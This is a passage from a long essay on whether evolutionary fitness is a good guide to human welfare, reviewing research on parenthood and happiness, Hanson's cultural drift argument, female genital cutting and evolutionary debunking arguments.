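When the researchers left relationship status out of the analysis, parents did better on every measure. When they included it, the gaps in happiness and life satisfaction were no longer statistically significant. People with partners tend to be happier and are also more likely to have children, so the effect of having a partner can look like an effect of having children if relationship status is left out.

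That doesn't rule out an effect. The interval for happiness runs up to 0.97 points, about as much as German men's life satisfaction fell when they lost their jobs. The result for life satisfaction is more informative because its interval is narrower and centred close to zero.

It is hard to judge how large the gain in meaning is. Apostolou and colleagues call it small, but 0.90 points is almost twice the unadjusted gap and nearly a full standard deviation, which most psychologists would call large. Yet in separate analyses of each country, parenthood accounted for about 2% of the remaining variation in meaning in Greece and less everywhere else, including practically none in China, Poland, Russia and Ukraine. It seems safest to say that parents probably find their lives somewhat more meaningful.

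These were convenience samples, made up of people the researchers could easily reach, so they may not represent their countries. The average participant was in their mid-thirties, so many of the "nonparents" will presumably have children later. A healthy 28-year-old who is engaged to be married may have no children and still have high expected fitness.

Studying older people avoids this problem. *Parenthood and life satisfaction in older age* (Pollmann-Schult, 2025) covers 114,513 people aged 60 and over in 32 European countries. After adjustment for health, income difficulties, partnership and other factors, parents rated their lives 0.078 points higher than nonparents on a scale from 0 to 10. People living with a partner rated their lives 0.363 points higher than those who weren't, and people struggling to live on their income rated theirs 1.088 points lower than those who weren't. Given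 how much people's ratings vary, a parent picked at random would be more satisfied than a comparable nonparent about 51% of the time.

The adjustments may hide part of the benefit, since adult children sometimes give their parents money or look after them when they are ill. The gap was 0.156 points in countries where many older people were poor, but only 0.025 where few were, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It was also larger in countries where people tended to agree that having children is a duty to society. Pollmann-Schult explains these differences by saying that children matter more to people who need their support, and that childless people suffer more where others disapprove of them.

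Neither explanation has much to do with fitness. A Dutch pensioner with three grown-up children has passed on the same share of their genes as a Bulgarian pensioner with three. The survey also counted people as parents if they had ever lived with a stepchild, an adopted child or a foster child, but it would not count a sperm donor who had never met his thirty children.

Money seems to explain much of the disagreement between studies. In *Children, Unhappiness and Family Finances*, Blanchflower and Clark (2021) used more than a million answers from Europeans and found that people with children were less satisfied with their lives. When they adjusted for difficulty paying the bills, almost all of the estimated effects of children became positive. Children may therefore be good for people apart from their cost, but the adjusted figures describe what parenthood might be like if parents didn't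 have to bear that cost.

Glass, Simon and Andersson (2016), in *Parenthood and Happiness*, compared 22 wealthy countries and found that American parents had the largest disadvantage in happiness relative to nonparents. The disadvantage was smaller in countries with more generous paid leave and childcare subsidies, and these policies were not associated with lower happiness among nonparents. If the relationship is causal, a government can make parents happier without any change in how many children they have.

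### Before and after a birth

Studies that follow the same people over time can show whether having a child changes their happiness. *A first glance into the black box of life satisfaction surrounding childbearing* found that parents' life satisfaction rose before the birth of their first child, especially among women, and was still raised in the year of the birth. It then declined, but recovered slightly by the fourth year. Satisfaction was not raised in the year of a second birth, and it fell markedly for both parents afterwards. A second child adds about as much to a parent's fitness as the first, so if satisfaction tracked fitness, it should rise with both.

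Other studies differ on how parents fare in the longer run. *Parents' life satisfaction prior to and following preterm birth* reports that parents of full-term babies were slightly more satisfied six months after the birth than two years before it. In China, according to *Mental health penalties of having a child*, women's life satisfaction dropped when they had their first child and had not recovered ten years later, while men's hardly changed. A mother and a father gain the same fitness from a child they share, so fitness can't explain that difference. It probably has more to do with who does the work of raising the child.

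Crespo, Kestler-Peleg and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Life Satisfaction Throughout the Gestation Process*, found that 231 Israeli mothers were, on average, more satisfied with their lives after giving birth than during pregnancy. Their mean score was 5.52 out of 7 five months after the birth and 5.99 after five years. But the study began with 549 women and drew mostly on families with above-average incomes. It also had no childless comparison group, so the mothers might have become more satisfied over those years anyway.

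Children may also strain a couple's relationship. Apostolou and colleagues found that, among people with partners, parents were less satisfied with their relationship than nonparents. But couples without children also often become less satisfied over time. *Transition to Parenthood and Marital Satisfaction* describes two earlier reviews. One found a similar decline among parents and nonparents, and the other found that parents ended up less satisfied.

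Parents usually say children make them happy. Apostolou and colleagues cite a survey of Greek-speaking parents in which over 97% agreed that love and other positive emotions were an advantage of having children. In a large European survey, about 90% of parents agreed that watching children grow up is life's greatest joy.

The researchers reconcile these answers with their own results by proposing that parents' feelings respond to changes in their children's prospects and then return to normal. When a daughter graduates, her parents are proud and delighted until they get used to it, much as in Rayo and Becker's model. Such moments are memorable, so parents think of them when asked about the joys of parenthood, but the moments are too rare to make much difference to average happiness.

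Apostolou and colleagues couldn't test the idea, because they didn't know how many children people had or how old those children were. Another study they cite also poses a problem for it. When researchers paged 329 American adults at random moments over a week, parents reported more happiness and meaning than nonparents. Apostolou and colleagues reply that everyday pleasures with children are too small and brief to affect overall well-being. But a hedonist thinks overall well-being consists of such moments. Unless something else explains the difference, such as parents being more likely to have partners, a hedonist should trust these momentary reports over a single rating of life as a whole.

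The theory may also explain too much. It originally predicted that parents would be happier than people without children, and the revised version predicts that the two groups will be about equally happy.

### Who becomes a parent

People don't become parents at random, so all of these comparisons are hard to interpret. Cheerful people may find partners more easily, and people who expect to enjoy children are more likely to have them.

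Suppose half of a population would rate their lives 7 with children and 6 without, and the other half would rate them 6 with children and 7 without. If everyone makes the choice that gives them the higher rating, parents and nonparents both average 7, and a survey would show no gap between them. An AI that concluded from this that children make no difference to happiness would be wrong, because every person surveyed would be a point worse off in the other group.

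Adjusting for differences between the groups helps, but researchers have to decide which ones to adjust for. *Prevalence and characteristics of childfree adults in Michigan (USA)* describes a study that found parents more satisfied, and a later analysis of the same data that found them less satisfied after adjusting for marital status. But having children makes couples less likely to divorce, so this adjustment can remove part of the effect of having children on satisfaction.

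Even following the same people over time doesn't remove the effects of timing. Couples are more likely to try for a baby when things are going well, so their satisfaction may rise before the birth and fall back afterwards for reasons unrelated to the child. Researchers can't avoid this problem by choosing at random who has a child, as they did by lottery with houses in Latin America.

### Personality and good moods

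The better evidence for a positive link comes from personality. Extraverts, who are sociable, tend to report more happiness than other people, while people high in neuroticism, who are prone to worry and low moods, tend to report less. If extraverts have more children and neurotic people have fewer, happiness and reproductive success will go together to some extent.

They do in the United States. Jokela, Alvergne and colleagues (2011) studied 15,729 people in two American surveys and found that both men and women had more children if they were more extraverted and less neurotic. *Geographic Variation in Personality is Associated With Fertility Across the United States* reports a similar pattern for neuroticism at the state level. Among the Ache of Paraguay, more extraverted men had more children, though the evidence in *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache* is weak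 overall.

Results from other samples are less consistent. Özoruç, Vermunt and colleagues (2025), in *Big Five Personality Traits and Trajectories of Fertility Expectations*, note that many studies link extraversion to having more children, but that studies of neuroticism have found positive, negative and no associations. *Individual and Environmental Predictors of Age of First Intercourse* also cites studies that found no association for one trait or the other. In rural Senegal, where birth rates and child mortality were high, Alvergne, Jokela and Lummaa (2010) found that women higher in neuroticism had more children. Senegalese villages are probably closer to ancestral conditions than Wisconsin is, so the American pattern may be recent.

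Even where temperament influences both happiness and number of children, it can't produce a strong link between them. Suppose extraversion has a correlation of 0.3 with happiness and 0.1 with number of children, and nothing else connects happiness with number of children. The correlation between them would then be only 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. It also wouldn't mean that children had made anyone happier, since temperament would be influencing both.

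Evolution may instead have made nearly everyone mildly happy. In *Why People Are in a Generally Good Mood* (2014), the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues point out that people in almost every country, including many who live in very hard conditions, feel slightly good when nothing in particular is happening. They argue that this is an adaptation, because people in a good mood are more sociable and creative, plan more and are more inclined to seek mates, which would have helped our ancestors reproduce.

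Diener and colleagues give a reason why people's usual mood might be above neutral. If correct, this would fill a gap in Herbert Spencer's argument, which couldn't show that the creatures selection favours are happy rather than just less miserable when things go well. But Diener and colleagues say the hypothesis needs more evidence, because a trait can be common and useful today even if its usefulness isn't why it spread.

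If they are right, we owe some of our happiness to natural selection. But we can't use a good mood that nearly everyone shares to tell who is reproducing successfully. A childless woman and her sister with five children would both have inherited it.

### Satisfied countries and large families

Comparing countries doesn't show a consistent link either. The ratings below come from the 2025 *World Happiness Report*, which averages polls from 2022 to 2024 that asked people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life. The birth rates are approximate and for 2024.

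| Country | Births per woman | Average life rating |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| Costa Rica | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| Israel | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| South Korea | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| Afghanistan | 4.8 | 1.4 |

Israelis have more than twice as many children as Finns or Costa Ricans and are about as satisfied. South Koreans have fewer children than all three and are less satisfied. Afghans have by far the most children and rate their lives lowest.

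Five hand-picked countries can't establish a correlation. Worldwide, countries with higher birth rates tend to have lower ratings, largely because they are poorer. Afghanistan's rating has more to do with decades of war, extreme poverty and Taliban rule than with large families. A national average also can't show whether the parents in a country are happier than their childless neighbours. But the table does show that a country's birth rate can't be used to judge how well its people live.

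Modern life might explain the mismatch between feelings and fitness. The mismatch could be smaller among people who live more as our ancestors did, by hunting, fishing, herding or growing their own food.

Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents for *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (2024). At most sites, people had the equivalent of less than $1,000 a year each, and only 64% of households received any cash during the study. Participants still rated their life satisfaction at 6.8 out of 10 on average. Four sites averaged more than 8, which is higher than Finland's average.

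The comparison with Finland somewhat overstates how well these communities do, because Galbraith and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were instead of using the ladder. People give higher answers to the satisfaction question, by about a point in the most recent surveys that allow a comparison. Subtracting a full point would lower the average from 6.8 to 5.8, which is still high for people with so little money. In the 2022 edition of the *World Happiness Report*, no country with an income below $4,500 per person averaged more than 5.5.

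Other research is less positive. *Subjective well-being across the life course among non-industrialized populations* (Gurven, Buoro and colleagues, 2024) reports average well-being scores of 3.2 out of 5 for the Punan and 3.8 for the Baka, both hunter-gatherers, and 3.4 for the Tsimane', who grow crops in Bolivia. Converted to a scale from 0 to 10, those scores are about 5.5, 7.0 and 6.0. Among nearly 7,000 people in forest communities in 23 low-income countries, averages ranged from 2.3 out of 5 in Ethiopia to 3.9 in India.

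Galbraith and colleagues make a good case that people can be satisfied without industrial wealth. Human emotions evolved when people owned very little, so it would be strange if satisfaction depended on owning a lot. But this doesn't show that living more like our ancestors makes people happy. The lowest site averaged only 5.1, although people there also depended directly on nature. Finns live about as differently from our ancestors as anyone, and they are very satisfied. The communities in the study are also contemporary societies, and many have suffered oppression and lost some of their traditions.

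The study also wasn't about reproduction, so it can't show whether people with more descendants were happier. Gurven and colleagues provide slightly more relevant evidence. In the forest communities, people in larger households were more satisfied, as were those who were married, better off or had others to rely on. A large household may contain grandparents and cousins as well as children, so this only hints at a positive link between reproduction and satisfaction. Among the Tsimane', who typically have large families, life satisfaction declined throughout adulthood and symptoms of depression rose. If satisfaction mainly reflected reproductive success, we might expect it to increase as people gained children and grandchildren, but declining health seems to matter more.

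### Are small families a hidden fitness strategy?

A defender of the fitness view could reply that counting children is the wrong test. Parents with one or two children can spend more on each. If those children do better in life and go on to leave more descendants, a small family might raise fitness in the long run. Contented Finns with one child would then be succeeding in evolutionary terms. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists whether low fertility is adaptive among the field's unresolved questions.

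In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this idea in Sweden. They began with about 14,000 people born in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929 and used official registers to trace their descendants up to 2009.

To estimate a person's long-run fitness, they worked out how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, given that descendant's age, sex and existing children. They multiplied each figure by the descendant's relatedness to the original person and added up the results. Suppose a woman has two living grandchildren, each expected to have 1.5 more children, and four great-grandchildren, each expected to have 1.8. Relatedness is 0.25 for grandchildren and 0.125 for great-grandchildren, so if she has no other descendants who will have more children, her estimated fitness is

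2 × 0.25 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.125 × 1.8 = 1.65

Small families did bring social advantages. People who grew up in families with one or two children got better marks at school, were more likely to go to university and earned more than those from families with seven or more. Some of these advantages lasted for generations, and the educational benefits were greatest in families that already had high social status.

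However, the small families did not catch up in number of descendants. The correlation between a person's number of children and their estimated long-run fitness was 0.84. Some correlation is inevitable, because people with more children start with more descendants. But if having fewer children were a way to increase long-run fitness, fitness should have levelled off or fallen beyond some moderate number of children. Goodman and colleagues found instead that it kept rising with each extra child, even though people in the study had an average of only 1.7 children.

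The data cover one generation from one part of a country with a generous welfare state, and the estimates depend on the birth and death rates of 2009 continuing. Still, this is much stronger evidence than a theoretical model of what might happen to someone's great-grandchildren. It also suggests that number of children is a fair measure of fitness in countries like Sweden, so researchers who ask about children and happiness are close to testing whether fitness and happiness go together.

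The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that parents make this trade because people evolved to seek wealth and status, which used to lead to more surviving children. In his account, the same desires lead parents in a modern economy to have only a few children and invest heavily in them.

Goodman and colleagues' results show that a better education, which many parents want for their children, now conflicts with fitness. They didn't measure happiness, so their results don't show that the better-educated descendants enjoyed their lives more.

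### Weakly related or opposed?

On average, evolutionary fitness and reported happiness seem to be weakly related, and the relationship is a little more likely to be positive than negative. In the best large comparison, among older Europeans, parents were slightly more satisfied than nonparents, and parents in several countries may also find more meaning in their lives. The clearer signs of harm come from particular groups, such as Chinese mothers and people who can't pay their bills.

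That average describes people who mostly chose whether to have children and when to stop, and few of them tried to have anything like as many descendants as they could. A couple who wanted two children and have two may be as happy as their childless neighbours, but that is no reason to think they'd be as happy with nine. If someone else pushed the number up, the extra children would be born to people who had been right to stop at two, or at none. Fitness and happiness could therefore be almost unrelated across the lives people now choose but strongly opposed in lives that maximise fitness.

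## Is cultural fitness a better guide to welfare?

Cultural fitness, meaning how well a practice or a whole culture survives and spreads, might be a better guide to welfare than genetic fitness. People can drop a custom that makes them miserable, which they can't do with a gene, and they tend to copy neighbours who seem to be doing well. A custom that has lasted for fifty generations has persisted despite many complaints, and it may contain information about what is good for people that none of them could have worked out alone.

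### Knowledge that nobody can state

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the best-known case for this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is bitter cassava, a starchy root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the rest for about two more days before baking it. Henrich reports that this takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

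Suppose a busy mother wonders what all this work is for. She finds that boiling alone removes the bitter taste, and that nobody falls sick soon after eating the boiled root. She sensibly drops the other steps and has more time for her children. Years later, her family develops goitres and nerve damage, because boiling leaves enough cyanide to poison people slowly. She is unlikely to connect these illnesses with the change in her cooking. The women who keep to the full procedure do so because their mothers did, and they don't know about the cyanide either.

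Henrich adds that the Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without taking the procedure. The crop spread, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of Africa.

Scott Alexander's 2019 essay on the book, *Book Review*, describes how people in Tierra del Fuego make arrows. They thin the feathers with water and saliva and tie them on with sinew from the back of a guanaco, a wild relative of the llama. Alexander argues that if clever individuals had worked out this method by reasoning, clever European explorers should have been able to do the same.

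An AI that trusted only the habits people could explain might have advised the Tukanoans to save time by skipping the washing. This is a good reason to investigate an old custom before changing it. But cassava is a favourable case, because cyanide harms health and reproduction, and reduces welfare on any theory. We also know from chemists' measurements of the cyanide that the washing protects people. The custom's age suggested that it might have a use, but not what the use was.

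The biologists Bret Weinstein and Heather Heying go further in *A Hunter-Gatherer's Guide to the 21st Century*, reviewed in Econlib's *Sermons from Evolutionary Biologists*. They presume that any burdensome, long-lasting cultural trait is adaptive. Even if they are right, someone judging whether a custom is good for people still has to ask what it is adaptive for.

### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

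Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, agrees that cultural evolution used to work well, but he thinks we have broken it. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), he compares culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed. By "culture" he means norms and status markers that people can't easily change on their own, such as the age at which respectable people marry. He isn't worried about technology or business methods, which individuals can vary and which are improving faster than ever.

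*I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024) explains the difference. Someone who wants to catch more fish can copy whoever catches the most. It is much harder to see which marriage customs work, so people copy successful people in general, including habits that had nothing to do with their success. Communities also punish people who break norms, which prevents small experiments. Hanson concludes that bad norms disappear mainly when whole cultures that hold them die out or lose ground to others. His argument that this no longer happens has four parts:

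1. **Variety.** Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. Nations absorbed them into a few hundred, and elites around the world now share one.
2. **Selection pressure.** War, famine and disease used to destroy cultures that had gone wrong, and their neighbours took over. Cultures now hardly ever die. The main pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.
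3. **Rate of change.** The world's population used to double about every thousand years. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty, so norms go out of date much sooner.
4. **Drift.** Activists win admiration by changing norms, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether the new norms help a culture last. People also slip back towards the habits of foragers, with more leisure and promiscuity and less religion and self-control.

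If mistakes arise faster and selection removes them more slowly, they will accumulate.

Hanson gives reasons to doubt that people can now correct mistaken norms by reasoning about them, without famines to do it. He thinks people mostly use reason to justify what they have already decided, and that norms are especially hard to judge. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he adds that values usually change through a fight, and that the winners have stories about why everyone should be pleased with the result. This is a fair warning against trusting our own approval of recent changes, but it applies equally to the norms of 1700, whose supporters had also won some fights.

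The argument also assumes that selection between cultures used to be strong enough to keep norms adaptive. Researchers doubt this part of the theory most, according to Smith's review of cultural group selection. Peasant cultures could have died out because of bad harvests or stronger neighbours, whatever their marriage customs.

### Falling birth rates

Hanson writes in *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* that his primary evidence comes from comparing today's cultural variety, selection pressure and rates of change with those of centuries ago. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* (2026), he calls the worldwide fall in fertility the clearest example of a maladaptive trend, because healthy species don't shrink in times of plenty, peace and health. He is measuring fitness by whether a line of people survives together with its norms. If fitness instead meant how easily a norm passes from one mind to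 another, the norm of having small families would be a great success, since it has spread to most of the world.

He gives two explanations for the fall. The first is that old habits are misfiring, and he lists nine ways this could happen, including contraception, long education, pensions that replace children as support in old age, and entertainment that distracts people from having children. The second is that weaker cultural evolution corrects such misfires more slowly and allows more bad norms to arise.

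Hanson's larger theory depends on the second explanation, but he has little direct evidence that corrections have become slower. He asked five AI language models how much faster healthy cultural evolution would correct the misfires. Their median estimate was about 5.5 times, so a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275. He describes no historical record of how quickly past cultures corrected such norms, so the estimate is little more than a guess.

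A commenter on the 2024 post argued that birth rates fell for mainly economic reasons: women can now earn as much as men, children contribute less to household income, and fewer children die. The commenter noted that Japan didn't cut its birth rate to imitate the West. Mises Wire objects that Hanson treats people as merely physical and ignores their ideas. It argues that couples have different numbers of children because they value children differently. Hanson could accept much of both replies, since pensions and wages are among the changes that might stop an old habit from working as it once did. But the replies show that birth rates could have fallen even if cultural evolution were as strong as ever.

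Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would eventually take over. There are about 400,000 Amish today, and if their population doubled every 20 years, there would be about 13 billion in 300 years. Hanson calls this a straightforward projection of current trends, but it assumes that hardly anyone changes their mind about family size for three centuries.

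*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a writer who interviewed Hanson and largely accepts his diagnosis, finds Hanson's forecast about innovation the weakest part of the argument. Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says his results are not a forecast. The anthropologist Robert Boyd thinks innovation depends less on population than it used to, because universities and other institutions now organise it. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics, but he accepts that machines could replace the missing researchers if human-level AI becomes cheap enough soon enough.

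### What Hanson recommends

*3 Levels of Culture Fixes* lists eight ways to make cultural evolution work again. Societies could return to premodern rates of poverty, famine and disease, return to premodern rates of war, split the world into dozens of insular cultures, or slow economic growth. They could also treat cultural activists as villains, restore the norms of cultures that were successful before 1700, let capitalism run everything from marriage to government, or have AIs compete until their wages fall to subsistence. Hanson presents these as possibilities and notes that some have terrible downsides.

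By mid-2026, in *The End of Culture*, he had set aside social collapse and fragmentation as terrible or infeasible. He now recommends steering culture deliberately. He thinks people would have to learn how to manage cultures, perhaps starting with companies. They would also need more competent governments and would have to value adaptation more, which he expects to be the hardest of the three.

Hanson favours futarchy, a form of government in which people choose the goals and betting markets help to choose the policies. For example, markets might estimate how well a small group will survive and grow, and its leaders would earn rewards when the estimate rose and lose their jobs when it fell. Hanson admits that most people don't care much about their group's adaptive success. He suggests that large groups might instead aim to bring forward an achievement that a collapse would delay, such as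 having a million people living in space.

Leaders with that incentive could raise the estimate by making life better, so that more people stayed and had children. They could also raise it, and earn the same reward from the market, by making contraception hard to get or keeping girls out of school.

### Lasting and living well

Hanson's central claim is that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through their distant descendants needs to have some. This is different from claiming that adaptive values are better for the people who hold them. Hanson accepts that people have other goals, and in *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* he proposes that a futarchy should prevent collapse while sacrificing as little as possible of its more mundane aims. On this view, a culture has to survive to serve its members, but its survival doesn't show how well it serves them, just as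 a hospital's solvency doesn't show how good its surgeons are.

He doesn't always keep to this modest claim. *Our Big Oops* mentions rising mental illness and drug addiction alongside falling fertility as plausible signs of maladaptation, and most readers will take that as a claim about how people's lives are going. In another essay, which *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes, he says he wants to assume that his culture's existence suggests it "will probably do well by me". He feels betrayed because he can no longer believe this. But a culture's survival never guaranteed that it would treat its members well, since a culture can last by sending its young men to die in successful wars.

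*3 Levels of Culture Fixes* also lists 32 trends of the past few centuries, which Hanson used in polls asking which trends were likely to be maladaptive. They include the abolition of slavery, laws against racial discrimination, and a shift from honour and duty towards happiness and the avoidance of suffering. Hanson doesn't call for slavery to return, but the list shows how much adaptiveness and welfare could differ. If caring about happiness turned out to be maladaptive, someone promoting adaptive values would have to persuade people to care about it less.

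*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a 2024 talk by Hanson, asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal societies, selection is working as it should. Hanson asks people to look at culture from the outside, but the losses he fears, such as less innovation and liberty, matter to people inside his own culture. A commenter on his 2026 post likewise asked why he wasn't celebrating the success of groups with high birth rates.

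*Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that Hanson's argument may be circular. The argument says that our culture will die because it is maladapted and that we want to save parts of it from natural selection, but this wish to resist selection is killing it. Hanson can avoid the circularity by saying that he values open inquiry and wants to combine it with whatever else a culture needs to survive. This plan is coherent, but the judgement that open inquiry is worth saving comes from Hanson's own values rather than from evolution.

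The philosopher Agnes Callard told him on their podcast, Minds Almost Meeting, that evolution can explain where our desires and motivations came from. But a purpose, she said, is something good that an action is meant to achieve, and it isn't clear to her that anyone could inherit one through evolution. Her point also applies to customs. Someone may keep a rule because it helped their great-grandparents' village outlast its neighbours, and still reasonably ask whether it does anyone any good.

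### How harmful customs spread

Boyd and his colleague Peter Richerson, who helped found the modern study of cultural evolution, argue that harmful customs are a normal by-product of the ability that gave us cassava processing. Their argument is a reason to doubt that customs were reliably useful until a few centuries ago, a view that Hanson's theory might suggest.

Testing every belief yourself is slow and sometimes fatal, as with wild mushrooms. Copying other people takes much less effort, but only if you accept most of what they tell you without checking. Someone who trusts others enough to wash cassava when nobody can explain why will also believe them about witches. Selection could have made people more suspicious, but then they would also have missed useful knowledge. Boyd and Richerson therefore expect people to be credulous enough to pick up some harmful beliefs, especially when the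 harm is hard to see.

A belief can also spread while reducing the number of children its holders have, because people learn from teachers, priests and friends as well as from their parents. Genes pass from parents to children, so a gene that prevents reproduction soon disappears. Suppose half the adults in a town believe that a long education should come before a family, and they average 1.5 children while the others average 2.5. If children always adopted their parents' view, the belief's share would fall from 50% to 37.5% in one generation.

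Now suppose that people with the belief are three times as likely to become teachers, so that 75% of teachers hold it. If a is the proportion of children who take their view from a teacher instead of a parent, the belief's share in the next generation is

(1 − a) × 37.5% + a × 75%

The believers' share is more than 50% whenever more than a third of the children follow their teachers. If half do, the share rises to about 56%, even though believers have 40% fewer children than everyone else.

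Boyd and Richerson use this kind of reasoning to help explain why birth rates fall as schools and professions become more important. The explanation doesn't require cultural evolution to have broken down, or show that the belief is bad for anyone, since the teachers may be delighted with their careers. A belief that spreads this way may help or harm the people who hold it, and we can't tell which from how well it spreads.

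### Female genital cutting in West Africa

Female genital cutting, a much more harmful example, involves removing part or all of a girl's external genitals, or otherwise injuring them, for non-medical reasons. It has no health benefits and can cause severe pain, bleeding and infection, as well as later problems with urination, sex and childbirth. Most of those who undergo it are too young to consent. Because it can also endanger the lives of women and their babies, one might expect it to reduce fitness and die out.

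Janet Howard and Mhairi Gibson investigated why female genital cutting persists in a 2017 paper in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. They used national health surveys from five West African countries, which asked women about their ethnic group, whether they had been cut and how many living children they had. They measured reproductive success by the number of surviving children, and compared cut and uncut women within ethnic groups with higher and lower rates of cutting.

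They found that girls were more likely to be cut in ethnic groups where genital cutting was more common. Women who matched the majority in their group also had higher fitness. Cut women had more surviving children than uncut women in groups where most women were cut, but fewer in groups where cutting was rare.

The likely explanation is social. Where nearly every family cuts its daughters, an uncut woman may find it harder to marry well or to get help from other women, and a cut woman may have the same trouble where cutting is rare. The surveys can't prove this, because women who differ from the majority may also differ in other ways. In a group where cutting is nearly universal, for example, uncut women might be more likely to have gone to school and to want small families. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

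Even if conformity does cause the difference, the finding is no reason to favour cutting. Howard and Gibson counted living children but didn't measure how much pain the women were in or what they would have chosen for themselves. The cut is the same injury in a village where everyone has it as in one where nobody else does. An AI that measured welfare by reproductive success would nonetheless recommend cutting in the first village and oppose it in the second. Cutting also seems to pass Weinstein and Heying's test, since it is costly, old and, in some groups, apparently adaptive.

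A harmful custom could last even if every parent cared only about their daughter's welfare. Suppose genital cutting lowers a girl's welfare by 3 units, and differing from her neighbours lowers it by 5. If everyone else cuts their daughters, a cut girl loses 3 and an uncut girl loses 5, so her parents cut her. If nobody else does, a cut girl loses 8 and an uncut girl loses nothing, so her parents don't cut her. Either custom can last for centuries, but every girl is 3 units worse off where cutting is the norm, and every family there would be better off if they all gave it up together. These numbers are invented, and the real injury may well be worse than any social penalty.

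The same finding could help people who want to end the practice. If a family's main reason for cutting is that other families do it, persuading one household at a time will be slow. Persuading many families in the same group to stop together removes the penalty for stopping, and the pressure to conform then protects girls by discouraging cutting.

### What follows from a culture's survival

A custom's long survival is some evidence that it is good for people, but how much depends on how it survived. The evidence is fairly strong if the people the custom burdens can see how others live and are free to change, and weak otherwise. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, but the people it harmed most had no say in whether it continued. Girls of five or ten similarly have no say in whether they undergo genital cutting.

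The growth of the Amish is an intermediate case. Their population has grown mostly because they have large families, and family size is weak evidence of whether their lives are good. Most young people who grow up Amish choose to join the church, which is more informative, although those who don't may have to give up much of the life they know. Asking both those who stayed and those who left about their lives would provide better evidence.

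Future welfare also depends on survival, since no one's life can go well unless people exist. People need *some* workable culture, though not necessarily the present one. If Hanson's projection came true, billions of people would be living in Amish villages. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* remarks that the Amish way of life seems fine, though not one its author would choose. Losing much that liberal societies value would be a real loss, but people's lives could still go well.

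An AI could therefore reasonably refuse to risk the collapse of everything people depend on, and it could investigate an old custom before advising anyone to drop it. But it would be wrong to assume that the longer a culture is likely to last, the better it is for its members. A culture that forbade its members to leave, kept girls from reading and punished doubt might last a very long time.

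## Does the evolutionary origin of our beliefs about welfare discredit them?

The case against equating welfare with fitness relies on ordinary judgements, for example that pain is bad for people and that a happy translator without children is doing well. A defender of the fitness view can reply that natural selection shaped those judgements. If people hold them only because they helped our ancestors reproduce, perhaps nobody should trust them or use them as evidence against the fitness view.

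This reply is an evolutionary debunking argument. Such arguments are meant to show that a belief is unjustified because selection produced it for reasons unconnected with its truth.

### Belief pills

The philosopher Richard Joyce explains the idea with an imaginary pill. You have believed for years that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and you find out that someone once slipped you a pill that causes that belief. You could just as easily have swallowed a pill that makes people believe he won. You should stop trusting your belief until you have checked it.

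Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of such arguments. Applied to pain, it goes like this:

1. We believe that pain is bad for us because natural selection disposed us to believe it.
2. Natural selection doesn't track the truth about what is good or bad for anyone. It would have favoured this belief whether or not it was true.
3. So we are not justified in believing that pain is bad for us, unless we have some other reason to believe it.

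This argument does not show that pain is harmless, because a belief with a suspect origin can still be true. Napoleon did lose at Waterloo, so the pill in the story produced a true belief, and you can regain your confidence in it by reading a history book. There may be no similar way to check the belief that pain is bad. Kahane points out that reasons in ethics eventually run out and leave us with intuitions, and it is hard to see what further principle could support the belief that pain is bad in itself.

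The first premise requires selection to explain the belief so completely that no process sensitive to the truth also helped produce it. An accident somewhere in the belief's history is not enough. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the hypotheses that leading debunkers use to explain morality. Those doubts matter more for complicated ideas about fairness than for pain, because it is easy to see why animals that enjoyed being burnt would leave few descendants. Saying that a belief spread by chance instead of by selection doesn't protect it from debunking, since, as Kahane notes, that would make its origin even more like the toss of a coin.

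### Street's dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) uses this kind of reasoning against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants, approves of, or would approve of after reflection.

Street begins with judgements that people make almost everywhere. They think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Hardly anyone thinks that a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it. Selection explains this pattern well, because creatures that valued their own death or attacked their young would have left fewer descendants.

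She thinks selection mostly worked indirectly, by shaping unreflective urges like a bird's urge to feed its chicks. Reflective judgement came later and built on those urges. If people had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and our considered views about murder would probably be different.

Realists have to say how natural selection's influence on our values relates to the independent truth about value. If they say the two are unrelated, then forming values under that influence is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. We would reach the truth only by remarkable luck, so most of our judgements about value would probably be wrong.

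A realist could answer that people can correct evolution's influence on their values by reflecting on them, and that they have given up many old prejudices. Street replies that reflecting on values means testing some of them against others. If they all come from the same unreliable source, we have no reliable ones to test the rest against.

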